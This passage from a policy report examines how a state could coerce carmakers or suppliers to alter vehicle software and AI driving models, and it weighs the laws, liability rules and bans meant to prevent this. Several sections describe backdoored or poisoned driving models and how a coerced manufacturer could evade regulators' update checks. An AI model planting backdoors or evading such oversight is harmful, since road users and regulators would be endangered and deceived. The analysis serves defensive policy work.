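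None of the toolbox's eleven scenarios involves a supplier delivering altered software on a state's orders. The toolbox links its recommendation to restrict high-risk suppliers only to the scenarios about political tension and rising costs, in which something fails to arrive. Someone using the toolbox alone could therefore conclude that such suppliers mainly threaten deliveries. However, the group says users can replace an outside attack with deliberate action by an insider, and its separate assessment of vehicles directly covers coerced sabotage. The group did not score the toolbox scenarios, so they can help people identify what could go wrong but not estimate how likely it is.

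### Australia's approach

Australia applied a narrower test to its 5G networks in August 2018. Its government warned operators about vendors likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions" from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law. The test is whether a foreign government can give a company orders outside the courts, and ownership matters only if it affects this. Read literally, the test would cover a secret demand from a security service but not an order that a company can contest before a judge. That reading would distinguish China from the United States more clearly than the EU's reference to "any form of pressure".

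Australian guidance has since become broader. In July 2024 the government directed federal bodies to identify and manage risks from foreign ownership, control or influence in the technology they use. In December 2024 it announced a Technology Vendor Review Framework, under which the government examines vendors that may pose a national security risk. A central review avoids the EU's problem of 27 authorities weighing the same facts differently. However, the July direction binds government bodies, so it could affect which cars a ministry buys, but it does not regulate a private carmaker's choice of lidar.

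### Rating an invented lidar maker

Company L is an invented firm that makes lidars with built-in object detection software. Its headquarters and software engineers are in a third country, and it assembles the lidars for European customers in the EU. L writes and signs new versions of the detection software, and the carmaker sends them to its cars. An authority might apply the EU criteria as follows:

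| Criterion | Company L | Effect on the risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the government | Research contracts with the defence ministry | Raises it |
| Laws and democratic checks | Firms must help the security services in secret and have no effective appeal | Raises it strongly |
| Ownership | A state fund holds 12%, and the founder controls most votes | Raises it slightly |
| Other pressure, place of manufacture | Assembly in the EU, software from headquarters | Raises it |
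| Power to withhold or to deliver something unauthorised | A replacement would take nine months, and L writes the updates | Raises it |
| Cybersecurity and control of its own suppliers | Passed an independent audit but will not name its subcontractors | Mixed |
| Attacks from the country's territory | The EU has publicly blamed hackers there | Raises it |
| Collection of vulnerabilities for attacks | Firms must report flaws to the state, but their use is unclear | Probably raises it |

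Most authorities would probably call L high-risk, although L is responsible for few of the factors in the table. It could name its subcontractors or ask the state fund to sell its shares, but it cannot change its country's laws. Moving the software team and the signing keys to the EU would help more than the assembly plant does, because the assembly workers have no influence over what the software detects.

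The criteria also make it hard for L to benefit from good behaviour. Its good record so far is weak evidence of what it would do under orders, since it may never have received any, although this seems unfair to the company.

An American maker of driving software would meet some of the same criteria because of US export controls and surveillance law. The authority could take American courts into account under the criteria, but it would have to judge for itself how much they reduce the risk.

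If L sold a simpler lidar that only measured distances and could not receive updates, its rating as a supplier would hardly change, but it would be much less able to alter a car's behaviour. A firm from the same country that provided the complete driving software would have far more control. An authority therefore needs both the criteria to judge how exposed the supplier is to coercion and the carmaker's analysis to judge what the supplier could do with its product.

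### Tracing parts and software

A carmaker can apply these criteria only to suppliers it knows about. Supply-chain mapping identifies who provides each part, who supplies that provider, and so on back to the raw material. The NIS Cooperation Group wants national authorities to be able to collect and combine this information, because a supplier that looks unimportant to each customer may serve an entire sector. The group lists poor visibility beyond Tier 1 as a typical weakness.

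Altana, a company that sells supply-chain mapping software, analysed more than 2.5 million transactions involving 12,903 automotive suppliers and 18 major US carmakers. It found 280,753 import transactions linked to Chinese or Russian suppliers and to the kinds of connectivity and automated driving components that the US connected vehicle rule covers. Of these, 275 were at Tier 1, 45,967 at Tier 2 and 234,511 at Tier 3. Altana also cites research by the consultancy Gartner, which found that only 17% of organisations can see much of their supply chain at Tier 3.

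Altana has an interest in making the problem look large, and its numbers provide little evidence about altered vehicle behaviour. In one of its examples, an American firm turns a Chinese silicon wafer into a radio chip, a manufacturer in Mexico installs the chip in a car, and the car enters the United States. The wafer's maker could stop deliveries, but a blank wafer contains no software and its maker does not design the circuit. A carmaker worried about sabotage should therefore look first for the few suppliers that write code, train models or control a network connection, wherever they are in the supply chain.

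Origin is hard to trace because a carmaker usually has a contract only with its Tier 1 suppliers, which may treat the names of their own suppliers as a trade secret. Distributors also mix stock from different factories, and a supplier can switch sources during production. Owners can use holding companies to hide their identities, and China's new rules on supply-chain investigations may discourage local firms from answering questions.

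Software is even harder to trace because nobody declares it at customs. If an engineer in one country trains a model and a colleague in another downloads it, import records will not show the transfer. It is also unclear what "origin" means for a model. The company may have its headquarters in Germany, its training team in China and its servers in Ireland, and may have started from a model that an American firm published. The risk of coercion depends most on where the people who can change the model and sign updates are located.

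A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, helps with part of this by listing a program's components with their versions and suppliers. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, a carmaker with good inventories can find the affected vehicles in hours instead of weeks. An inventory for an AI model can also list the training datasets, the starting model and the firms that labelled the data. A digital fingerprint of the model file lets the carmaker check that the car has the approved version.

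But an inventory identifies components without showing what they do. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. A contributor had planted it after working on the project for about two years under the name Jia Tan. An accurate inventory would have listed the tool and its version with no sign of the backdoor, and would have become useful only after the discovery. A coerced supplier would also write its own inventory, so it could leave out whatever it wanted to hide. The carmaker can check parts of the inventory by analysing the delivered files, but it cannot tell from a model's parameters which data the supplier used to train it.

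### Multiplying probabilities

An analyst could try to estimate the likelihood directly by splitting the attack into three steps and multiplying their probabilities:

$$P = P(\text{order}) \times P(\text{compliance} \mid \text{order}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{compliance})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance that the supplier complies if it receives an order. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

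| Step | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state gives the order in a given year | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |
| The supplier complies | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| The alteration works and nobody detects it in time | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| All three | 0.005% | 0.95% | 190 |

The annual probability of a successful attack is between 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 105. If the risk stayed the same every year, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 years, roughly the life of a car, would be between 0.075% and 13%.

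This range is too wide for many decisions. If an attack would cause €10 billion in damage, the expected annual loss would be between €500,000 and €95 million. A government could not tell from this whether a precaution costing €20 million a year was worth the money.

The calculation is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Scholars have argued at length over whether Chinese law obliges companies to comply, but settling this would narrow the range by a factor of only 1.9. Better experiments on whether backdoors survive in real cars could narrow it by a factor of up to 5. The largest uncertainty is whether a state would give the order at all, and statutes and laboratory tests provide little evidence about that.

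An analyst should also avoid adding up such figures for different suppliers as if they were independent. A state that decided to sabotage cars would probably do so during a serious conflict and might give orders to several firms at once. Several fleets could then fail in the same year after many years without an incident.

### When the attacker adapts

A more basic objection is that a state chooses whether and how to attack, and its choice depends on the defences. Fixed probabilities are better suited to accidental faults, such as brake failures, which nobody aims at the carmaker's weakest point. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox made this argument about terrorism in 2011, pointing out that terrorists can research their options before they decide, so a defender who relies on estimated attack probabilities may protect the wrong targets.

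For example, suppose a state can either plant a backdoor or send a malicious update, and each would succeed 40% of the time. A carmaker then introduces model scanning that reduces the backdoor's chance of success to 10%. An analyst who assumes that the state is equally likely to use either route will calculate that the average success rate has fallen from 40% to 25%. But a state that knows about the scanning will send the update, which still has a 40% chance of success.

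Adversarial risk analysis tries to account for this by modelling the attacker's decision. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes it as a response to two problems: conventional risk analysis cannot represent an intelligent adversary's strategy, and standard game theory assumes that the two sides know a great deal about each other's goals and beliefs. The paper applies the method to insiders, who, like a coerced supplier, have legitimate access. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020), other researchers have used it to choose routes for convoys at risk of ambush and to advise a shipowner on piracy.

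Camacho and colleagues applied the method to automated driving. The defender writes down how attractive each attack $a$ would be to the attacker, given the defences $c$:

$$\psi(a,c) = p(\text{success} \mid a,c)\,u(\text{success}) + p(\text{failure} \mid a,c)\,u(\text{failure})$$

Here $p$ is the attacker's own estimate of the chances and $u$ is the value the attacker places on each outcome. The defender does not know either, so a computer draws plausible values at random, works out the attacker's best choice and repeats this thousands of times. If one attack is the best choice in 3% of the runs, the defender uses 3% as its probability. These probabilities depend on the defences, because changing the defences changes the attacker's choices.

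The example simplifies a real case of a company that rents out automated vehicles. A terrorist group and a criminal gang can attack its perception software, and the terrorists can also jam its signals. Either group can instead attack one of two competing companies. The rental company has €3,400 to spend on protection and must buy at least basic insurance. The best combination was basic insurance, a module that makes the AI more robust, and better patching and monitoring. With this combination, the loss exceeded in only 5% of simulated years fell from €1.32 million to about €60,000.

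Camacho and colleagues' example shows that the method can work for automated vehicles, but they include no state among the attackers and treat malicious updates from the supply chain as a non-targeted threat. Their model therefore leaves out a supplier's or government's decision to send such an update, which is the strategic choice that matters most for coercion.

A very simple version for a coercing state might look like this. The state gains $G$ if the sabotage works and loses $D$ if someone traces it back, for example through lost exports or retaliation. With a probability of success $s$ and a probability of discovery $d$, it gives the order only if

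$$s\,G > d\,D.$$

Suppose $s$ is 30% and $d$ is 60%. The state then gives the order only if it values success at more than twice the harm from discovery. An analyst who believes that the ratio $G/D$ is at most 1 in peacetime would conclude that the state never gives the order in peacetime. In a war, sabotage may be worth much more and lost exports may hardly matter. If the analyst then considers any ratio from 0 to 10 equally likely, the probability of an order is 80% and the probability of a successful attack is 24%.

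Now suppose the carmaker halves $s$ to 15%. The state then needs a ratio above 4, so the chance of an order falls from 80% to 60% and the chance of a successful attack falls to 9%. If the chance of an order had stayed at 80%, the chance of a successful attack would have been 12%. In this model, a defence can stop some attacks and deter others. If the state has another route, as in the example with the update, the defence may help much less than the calculation with a fixed chance of an order implies.

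The method does not remove uncertainty about a state's intentions, since someone still has to guess $G$ and $D$. It also demands more analysis than standard approaches, as *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) concedes. Camacho and colleagues say much the same but think the effort is worthwhile when so much is at stake. For a carmaker, the most practical use is probably to compare defences. The carmaker can test whether a measure such as local control over updates still looks good under very different assumptions about the state, even if nobody can agree on the probability of an attack.

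## Legal duties, liability and reputation as a restraint on manufacturers

A state that wants to interfere with cars through their manufacturer needs someone at the company to carry out its order, and a company that sells cars abroad has a lot to lose by doing so. In its assessment of connected vehicles, the NIS Cooperation Group calls legal consequences and reputational damage "an effective barrier" against manufacturers abusing their remote access. It gives much the same reason for expecting them to keep their driving AI working properly. However, it considers this barrier inadequate when a government or military can coerce the manufacturer. The group cites no study for either claim.

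### What the law requires, and of whom

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Carmakers that need type approval | Since July 2022 for the first new models | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |
| EU type approval law, including recalls | Carmakers, parts makers and importers | Since 2020 | Recall, and fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
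| NIS2 | Larger companies that build vehicles in the EU | National laws were due in October 2024 | Fines of up to €7 million or 1.4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products, but not of whole cars | In full from 11 December 2027 | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act | For vehicles, mainly the Commission as author of the technical rules | From 2 August 2028 | Whatever type approval law provides |
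| New Product Liability Directive | Carmakers, parts and software makers, importers | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Damages, with no upper limit in EU law |

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) deals with cybersecurity most directly. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree on common vehicle rules. It requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding and treating risks, from development until the last car of a type leaves the road. An authority certifies the system for up to three years at a time. For each type of vehicle, the carmaker must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and manage risks from its suppliers. At least once a year, it must report new attacks to the authority and confirm that its protections still work.

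The regulation's list of threats already includes hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", as well as software manipulated before an otherwise intact update process begins. These entries describe a coerced supplier's work quite well. The prescribed remedies are best practice in development and secure update procedures, and the manufacturer has to apply both.

The authority checks the manufacturer's documents and then tests a sample of the protective measures, either alone or with the manufacturer. The regulation requires it to focus on the risks rated high in the risk assessment. Because the manufacturer writes that assessment, a coerced manufacturer could give a low rating to the module containing the hidden function, making the authority less likely to test it.

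Suppliers have no direct duties under Regulation 155. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval and that they have to pass the requirements on to their suppliers, for example through contracts. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025) compared 16 standards and regulations for connected cars and found that enforcement in the supply chain often depends on how much influence the carmaker has over its suppliers. A small carmaker that buys its driving software from a much larger firm may have very little influence over it.

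The threat of losing approval can change a manufacturer's decisions when the authority can see whether it complies. Porsche, for example, stopped selling its petrol-engined 718 models in the EU because adapting their connected components to the cybersecurity requirements was not worth the cost, according to Weber and Pericàs Riera.

NIS2 requires vehicle manufacturers, among many other companies, to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from direct suppliers, and to report serious incidents. However, it mainly protects a company's own networks and services. It would cover a Chinese carmaker's factory in Hungary, but normally not the company's software department in Shenzhen.

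The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost all products with a digital connection, but it excludes vehicles because Regulation 155 already covers them. The NIS Cooperation Group notes that the Act does apply to components sold separately, unless they are spare parts, and that these components may include software for use in a car. A driving model that the carmaker installs before type approval would usually be part of the vehicle, so the Act adds little protection against an altered model.

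The AI Act reaches vehicles indirectly. When the Commission writes technical rules for AI that serves as a safety component in a vehicle, it has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. These include good training data, human oversight, robustness and, where appropriate, measures against "data poisoning" and "model poisoning". The Act is the only law in the table that explicitly mentions tampering with training. The NIS Cooperation Group expected these provisions to apply in full from 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties in an omnibus law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, they now apply from 2 August 2028. Even then, carmakers will have only those new duties that the Commission has written into type approval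 rules.

### Recalls and damages

If a car already on the road turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer must correct the fault, and authorities in the EU can order a recall or stop sales. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and must notify the road safety agency, NHTSA, within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect.

Recall law works well against a backdoor that an honest carmaker finds in a supplier's model, because the carmaker wants to remove it and can send out a clean version. If the carmaker planted the backdoor, the authority can still take the cars off the road, but the repair has to come from that same carmaker, because few other organisations would have the source code, the training data and the signing key.

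The new Product Liability Directive makes compensation easier to obtain. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. This includes defects that arise after the sale through updates they control. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the injured person may need to show only that it is likely. This matters for driving models because attacks on them are likely to be hard to prove.

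People injured by a car from outside the EU can claim from the importer, but the manufacturer bears the cost only if the importer is one of its subsidiaries or can recover the money from it. A German court's judgment may be hard to enforce in China.

The directive also leaves out much of the damage a state might want to cause. It covers death, injury, destroyed data and damage to private property, but not damage to the defective product itself or lost business income. If a remote command immobilised 100,000 cars without hurting anyone, the owners would have few claims under the directive, although contract law might help some of them.

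In most member states, an honest carmaker can also avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The mathematical proofs that some backdoors are undetectable could support this defence, but it would be weaker if the carmaker had never tried to scan its supplier's model and an available scanner would have found the backdoor. Liability therefore gives honest carmakers some reason to inspect what they buy.

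### Who checks an update

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the manufacturer has to record the purpose of each software update, the systems it may affect and whether it changes anything relevant to type approval. The record must also include confirmation that the update "has undergone and successfully passed verification and validation procedures". The manufacturer carries out these procedures and gives the confirmation.

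An authority can audit the records. According to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed guidance document for Regulation 156 describes how manufacturers can demonstrate compliance through documentation, presentation and audit. An auditor can use these to check whether a company tests its updates and keeps proper records. The auditor would need the model itself and a good scanner to check whether a particular model contains a backdoor, and might still miss it.

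The manufacturer also decides whether an update affects the approval and, if it does, must involve the authority before releasing it. A retrained perception model may add no function and change no approved value on paper, so a coerced company could present it as an ordinary improvement. China's industry ministry has more control, since carmakers need its approval before they change automated driving functions over the air. But officials who approve a change based on a description still have to trust that the description is accurate.

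The rules for updates are also still being phased in. The Vehicle Certification Agency lists July 2029 as the last EU date, which applies to new vehicles that several companies complete in stages. A Stellantis presentation (Zastrow, 2021) described harmonising the laws on such updates to already registered cars as an open task.

### What a company has to weigh

The incentive to obey an order can be written down simply. Suppose a government orders a carmaker to alter the software in its exported cars. $F$ stands for the fines and damages the company would have to pay abroad if investigators traced the alteration to it, $R$ for the profits it would lose there, and $p$ for the chance of being traced. $H$ is the harm its own government would do to it for refusing, for example by withdrawing loans and licences or detaining managers. $C$ is any compensation it gets for obeying. China's intelligence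 law, for instance, promises to make up for property losses. A company that cared only about money would obey if

$$p\,(F+R) < H + C.$$

Foreign governments can raise $F$ by increasing fines, but only up to a limit. They cannot take more than the company owns or earns within their reach. If $W$ is the value of everything the company could lose abroad, foreign penalties stop deterring it once

$$p\,W < H + C.$$

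For example, a carmaker might have €12 billion at stake abroad, while its government could cost it €4 billion for refusing an order. Leaving compensation aside, even if penalties took the whole €12 billion, the carmaker would refuse only if the chance of being traced were above one in three. For a carmaker with €60 billion at stake, the threshold would be one in 15. If refusing could cost the first carmaker €15 billion, it would obey even if it were certain to be caught.

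Coercion weakens this restraint, as the NIS Cooperation Group argues, but the effect varies widely between companies. A large exporter with factories in Europe has much more to lose than a Tier 2 supplier that sells only to other firms in its own country. European authorities could seize or close the plant that BYD has decided to build in Hungary, for example. Staff in Shenzhen could still write a malicious update, but BYD would risk losing the plant if it obeyed a state order to do so.

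Foreign penalties would probably deter a carmaker least in a war. Sanctions would end most trade between the two sides anyway, so the company would have little foreign business left to protect by refusing its government's order. In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Renault handed over its majority stake in the Russian carmaker Avtovaz for a symbolic rouble. A Chinese carmaker could lose its European business just as quickly in a war over Taiwan, which is also when its government would be most likely to give such an order.

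Managers and engineers also weigh the risks to themselves. A manager who refuses a state's order may be detained at home, while one who obeys can often stay safe by not travelling to the country where the cars crash. The formula also leaves out conscience. Many engineers would refuse to make cars dangerous, whatever the consequences for themselves. This makes it harder for a state to carry out such a plan, but the state needs only a few people who are willing or who don't know what their work is for.

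### Volkswagen's emissions software

The NIS Cooperation Group is too confident in legal duties, liability and reputation as a barrier, even where nobody coerces the manufacturer. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering movement, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The exhaust cleaning worked fully during a test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

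Volkswagen had installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide, starting with the 2009 model year in the United States. The cars passed approval for years. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted the deception to regulators.

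The diesel emissions scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, repairs, buybacks and damages. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties. Courts in the United States and Germany sent several employees to prison. The FBI arrested one of them, Oliver Schmidt, at Miami airport on his way home from a holiday. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, also faced US charges but stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

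A penalty of this size did not prevent the fraud because the people responsible evidently did not expect to be caught. If the software saved a hypothetical €300 per car, Volkswagen would have saved €3.3 billion on 11 million cars. Against a potential loss of €30 billion, cheating would be profitable on average if the chance of discovery was below 11%. This incentive would exist even if nobody at Volkswagen did the calculation. Daimler and Fiat Chrysler later paid large US settlements over their own diesel emissions, so Volkswagen was probably not alone in underestimating the risk.

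The repair also shows the problem with letting a manufacturer fix its own software. Volkswagen wrote an update that removed the test recognition, and the German vehicle authority approved it. But the update also introduced a function that reduced exhaust cleaning when the outside temperature was below 15 °C or above 33 °C. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this function was a defeat device too, and that EU law allows such devices only in narrow circumstances.

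However, most of the differences between state-ordered sabotage and Volkswagen's fraud would make the sabotage harder to stop. Volkswagen's cars emitted excess pollution on every ordinary journey, so anyone with the right equipment could measure it. The EU responded by adding on-road emissions tests to type approval, but road tests would probably miss a dormant backdoor in a driving model.

Volkswagen's home government also acted against the company in the end. German authorities ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars, and prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion and charged its managers. A government that had ordered the alteration itself would hide the evidence and protect the people who carried it out, and might punish anyone who talked to foreign investigators.

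Sabotage is less likely than emissions fraud of the kind Volkswagen committed. Volkswagen's managers could tell themselves that they were only bending an environmental rule, and the company profited from every car it sold. Altering a model so that it overlooks pedestrians would be an attempt to kill people and would earn the company nothing, so a company would have hardly any reason to do it unless a government ordered it. Manufacturers are therefore strongly deterred from sabotage on their own initiative, but more by the lack of profit than by the threat of legal punishment.

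### How much reputation costs

Buyers say a car's country of origin matters to them. Hegyi and Erdődi received about 300 responses to a survey on connected cars, roughly 90% of them from Europe. A large majority expressed concerns about Chinese cars when asked which countries' cars they would not buy. Many gave geopolitical reasons, while others mentioned quality or specific safety problems. Respondents rarely rejected Japanese cars. A few wrote, when asked about their preferences, that they would take "anything but Chinese or American cars".

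This is weak evidence about European buyers in general. Hegyi and Erdődi do not explain how they found the 300 respondents, who chose to answer and may be unusually interested in the subject. The paper is also inconsistent about whether respondents had to name a country. According to the text, they had to name at least one, which would exaggerate distrust. But the printed question, "Is there a country you wouldn't choose a car from?", allowed them to answer no. It appears at the end of the questionnaire, after several questions about cars sending data to manufacturers and other companies. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they may have been thinking about surveillance when they answered.

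The survey measured buying intentions, which often differ from what people actually buy. Chinese brands still sold hundreds of thousands of vehicles in Europe in 2025. Nearly 60% of Hegyi and Erdődi's respondents believed that their own cars sent data to both the manufacturer and third parties, but many seemed resigned to this because they saw no alternative.

Buyers also seem to react mildly to security disclosures, judging by sales. Jeep's US sales rose about 25% in 2015, even though a remote hack that summer led to a recall. EconoTimes reported that Yutong's overseas bus sales rose by 22.49% while customers were reviewing the security of its buses. Both companies might have sold more without the bad publicity, and neither had done anything malicious.

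Share prices fall after security incidents, but usually not by much. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. Investors can react much more strongly when a company's own product causes the damage. In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and its shares fell by 11% in one day. The shares recovered within a year, and the company kept about 97% of its existing subscription revenue.

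Customers evidently forgive a company for a serious mistake if they believe it was a mistake. This weakens deterrence because a carmaker coerced into adding a backdoor could plausibly call it an honest mistake too. The company's reputation would suffer badly only if investigators could prove intent. They could do so with Volkswagen because the test-recognising software was ordinary code and employees had discussed it in writing.

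Volkswagen also shows that a company's sales can recover after deliberate deception. It sold more cars worldwide in 2016 than in 2015 and overtook Toyota as the largest carmaker, although its namesake brand did badly in the United States. Sabotage that killed people would presumably cause a much stronger reaction, but no study of sales or share prices can measure that reaction because no carmaker has been caught committing such sabotage.

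A scandal at one company may also hurt others from the same country. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues) found that Volkswagen's emissions scandal reduced the US sales and share returns of other German carmakers. If a Chinese carmaker sabotaged its cars on Beijing's orders, buyers would have even more reason to distrust every other Chinese brand, since the government could give them the same order. The government has to take this wider loss into account, while the company that obeys does not. Reputation may therefore restrain the state more than the company, at least in peacetime, when the state still cares about its exports.

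### Restrictions at sensitive sites

Armed forces and defence companies can act on distrust without proof. The i Paper reported in April 2025 that British defence companies had told staff not to connect their phones to Chinese electric cars. In late 2025 Israel's army began withdrawing about 700 Chinese cars it had issued to officers. Poland's military barred Chinese cars from its protected sites in February 2026. The US ban at Kadena and the Chinese restrictions on Teslas are further examples.

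These measures mainly concern microphones, cameras and location data, except for the Kadena ban, whose technical reasons are not public. They are poor evidence that anyone has found altered driving software. Parking cars outside a base also does little against a malicious update, which could still cause a crash on the way there.

The direct commercial damage is small because few buyers work at such sites. Restrictions can still influence other customers, particularly public authorities that buy whole fleets. They also give a manufacturer something specific to negotiate. Tesla underwent a data security test in China to regain access, and manufacturers of Chinese cars could respond similarly if Western militaries specified what the manufacturers would have to prove.

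### What manufacturers have offered

Most of the assurances manufacturers have given so far concern data, such as Yutong's use of servers in Frankfurt and Tesla's data centre in Shanghai. Local storage can protect drivers' privacy, but it does not change the manufacturer's ability to update the vehicle's software.

Certificates are another common response. Many of the industry's standards are voluntary, and according to Hegyi and Erdődi's overview, ISO/SAE 21434 has no official supervision or sanctions. Like the questionnaires in the Danish bus review, a certificate under such a standard is evidence of sound procedures but very little evidence of what the company would do under secret orders.

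Huawei accepted a much deeper inspection of its telecoms equipment in Britain. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined the source code of Huawei products for British networks. Huawei paid for the centre, and British officials later supervised it through an oversight board. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance. The centre had found poor software engineering, which British officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. It had also struggled to confirm that the networks were running the code it had examined. A similar centre for driving software would face the same difficulty with every update. It would also have to examine the driving models, which is harder than reviewing source code.

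TikTok went further in the United States by separating the people who write the software from those who release it. Under its "Project Texas", the American company Oracle was to inspect the app's source code, compile it and deliver the result to the app stores. A carmaker could do the same by giving an independent company in Europe the only key that can sign updates for its European cars. The development team in China would still write the updates, but it could not send them directly to the cars.

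Such a separation would change the company's incentives as well as its technical abilities. An order from the Chinese government to release a malicious update would no longer be enough, because a European company outside its jurisdiction would also have to approve the update. The European company would be subject to European law and would have no reason to fear the Chinese security services, unless its staff had family in China. It could compare versions, insist that every car receive the same file and hold back all updates in a crisis. A well-made backdoor could still get past its tests, and the company would have less time to look for one in urgent security fixes.

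## Bans based on a supplier's origin, and how manufacturers have responded

If a European company held the signing key for a Chinese carmaker's updates, it could limit what the developers in China did, but their code would still be in the car. The United States has decided to keep the code out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its connected vehicle rule as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The rule took effect on 17 March 2025 and contains three main bans, which start to apply at different times.

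| What the rule bans | From when |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars with connectivity or automated driving software from firms linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Importing connectivity hardware from such firms | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts that do not belong to a model year |
| Selling connected cars, if the carmaker itself is under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |

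Connectivity covers anything in the car that communicates by radio above 450 megahertz, such as over mobile networks, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Automated driving covers systems that can do all of the driving for a sustained period, even if only in certain areas, so the ban starts at Level 3.

The ban on carmakers is the strictest because a Chinese-owned company cannot avoid it by buying its modems and software from American firms. Such a company is also not allowed to run a robotaxi service in the United States.

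### Who counts as Chinese or Russian

A firm is linked to China or Russia if it has its headquarters or main place of business there, or if it is organized under either country's laws. A German supplier's subsidiary in Shanghai therefore counts as Chinese. A firm elsewhere also counts if someone from either country has the power to decide important matters for it. This power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a contract or an informal arrangement, and it counts even if nobody has ever used it.

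A product does not count as Chinese just because Chinese citizens worked on it. A firm in Munich, for example, can employ Chinese citizens to write its software. However, this exception covers only citizenship, so the software might still count as Chinese if an engineer who lives in Shanghai works on it remotely for the Munich firm.

### Declarations and exceptions

Carmakers do most of the checking. At least 60 days before they first import or sell a new model year, they must submit a declaration of conformity certifying that the covered software does not come from a firm linked to China or Russia. Importers of connectivity hardware do the same for their parts. Someone with authority to bind the company signs the declaration, and US law punishes false statements to the government with up to five years in prison.

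A carmaker must also certify that it has investigated its supply chain. Someone must record the author, time, component and supplier for every proprietary addition to the software. This can be difficult because suppliers treat source code as a trade secret. The rule allows a supplier to send confidential documents directly to the bureau on request, so a carmaker may vouch for the origin of code it has never seen. The bureau can verify a declaration but does not have to, and a software update alone does not require a new declaration.

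These duties require carmakers to establish who wrote the software but not to check what it does, so a carmaker could comply fully without ever scanning a driving model for a backdoor.

A company that wants to do something the rule forbids can apply for a specific authorisation. It must describe how it would limit the Chinese or Russian government's influence over the product, and it can offer safeguards such as software validation or controls on who can access the code. The bureau weighs the risks of data theft and remote manipulation. It normally decides within 90 days and does not publish its decisions.

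### The in-vehicle AI that the rule misses

The Commerce Department concentrated on data transmission and remote manipulation, according to Rhodium Group, so the rule mainly targets malicious updates and remote commands. It offers much weaker protection against a model altered in training or a manipulated sensor.

The rule's most important gap is Level 2 driver assistance. An American carmaker could still buy a Level 2 perception model trained in Shanghai, as long as the software did not also run the car's connectivity. The rule also does not cover driver monitoring software that meets the same condition.

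The rule also doesn't cover cameras, radars and lidars, even in a Level 3 car. The department believed that covering driving hardware would disrupt supply chains more than the gain in security justified. The rule also exempts firmware, the software that directly controls a particular device. A Chinese lidar maker that builds object detection into its product could probably keep selling it in the United States, but the same software would be illegal on a Level 3 car's main computer. Rhodium Group expected the department to add lidars, cameras and processors later.

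An exemption also lets carmakers keep software components that a Chinese firm finished before 17 March 2026, provided that no firm linked to a foreign adversary maintains or alters them afterwards. This prevents the original developer from adding anything new, but a backdoor planted before that date could legally stay in the car.

It is unclear how parts of the rule apply to trained models. The definition of covered software does not mention training data or labels, so a Chinese labelling contractor may or may not count as one of the software's developers. Open-source software is exempt unless a company modifies it for its own product and does not release the modified version. A carmaker that retrained a freely available Chinese model and did not release the result would therefore seem to lose the exemption. The exemption may not cover models at all, because publishing a model's parameters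 is not the same as publishing source code that people can read.

The rule exempts vehicles over 4,536 kilograms, including heavy trucks and most city buses, like those Ruter tested. JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech* notes that the bureau intended to propose a separate rule for commercial vehicles. The hardware ban also excludes diodes and transistors, the sort of parts whose absence stopped Honda's plant in Mexico. Excluding them is sensible in a rule against altered behaviour, since a diode cannot run code, but the rule therefore does little about the leverage suppliers gain from being able to withhold parts.

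### What companies have changed

As early as late 2024, the suppliers' trade association, Mema, pointed out that global teams write automotive software together, and asked whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code". AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports this and several of the companies' later responses.

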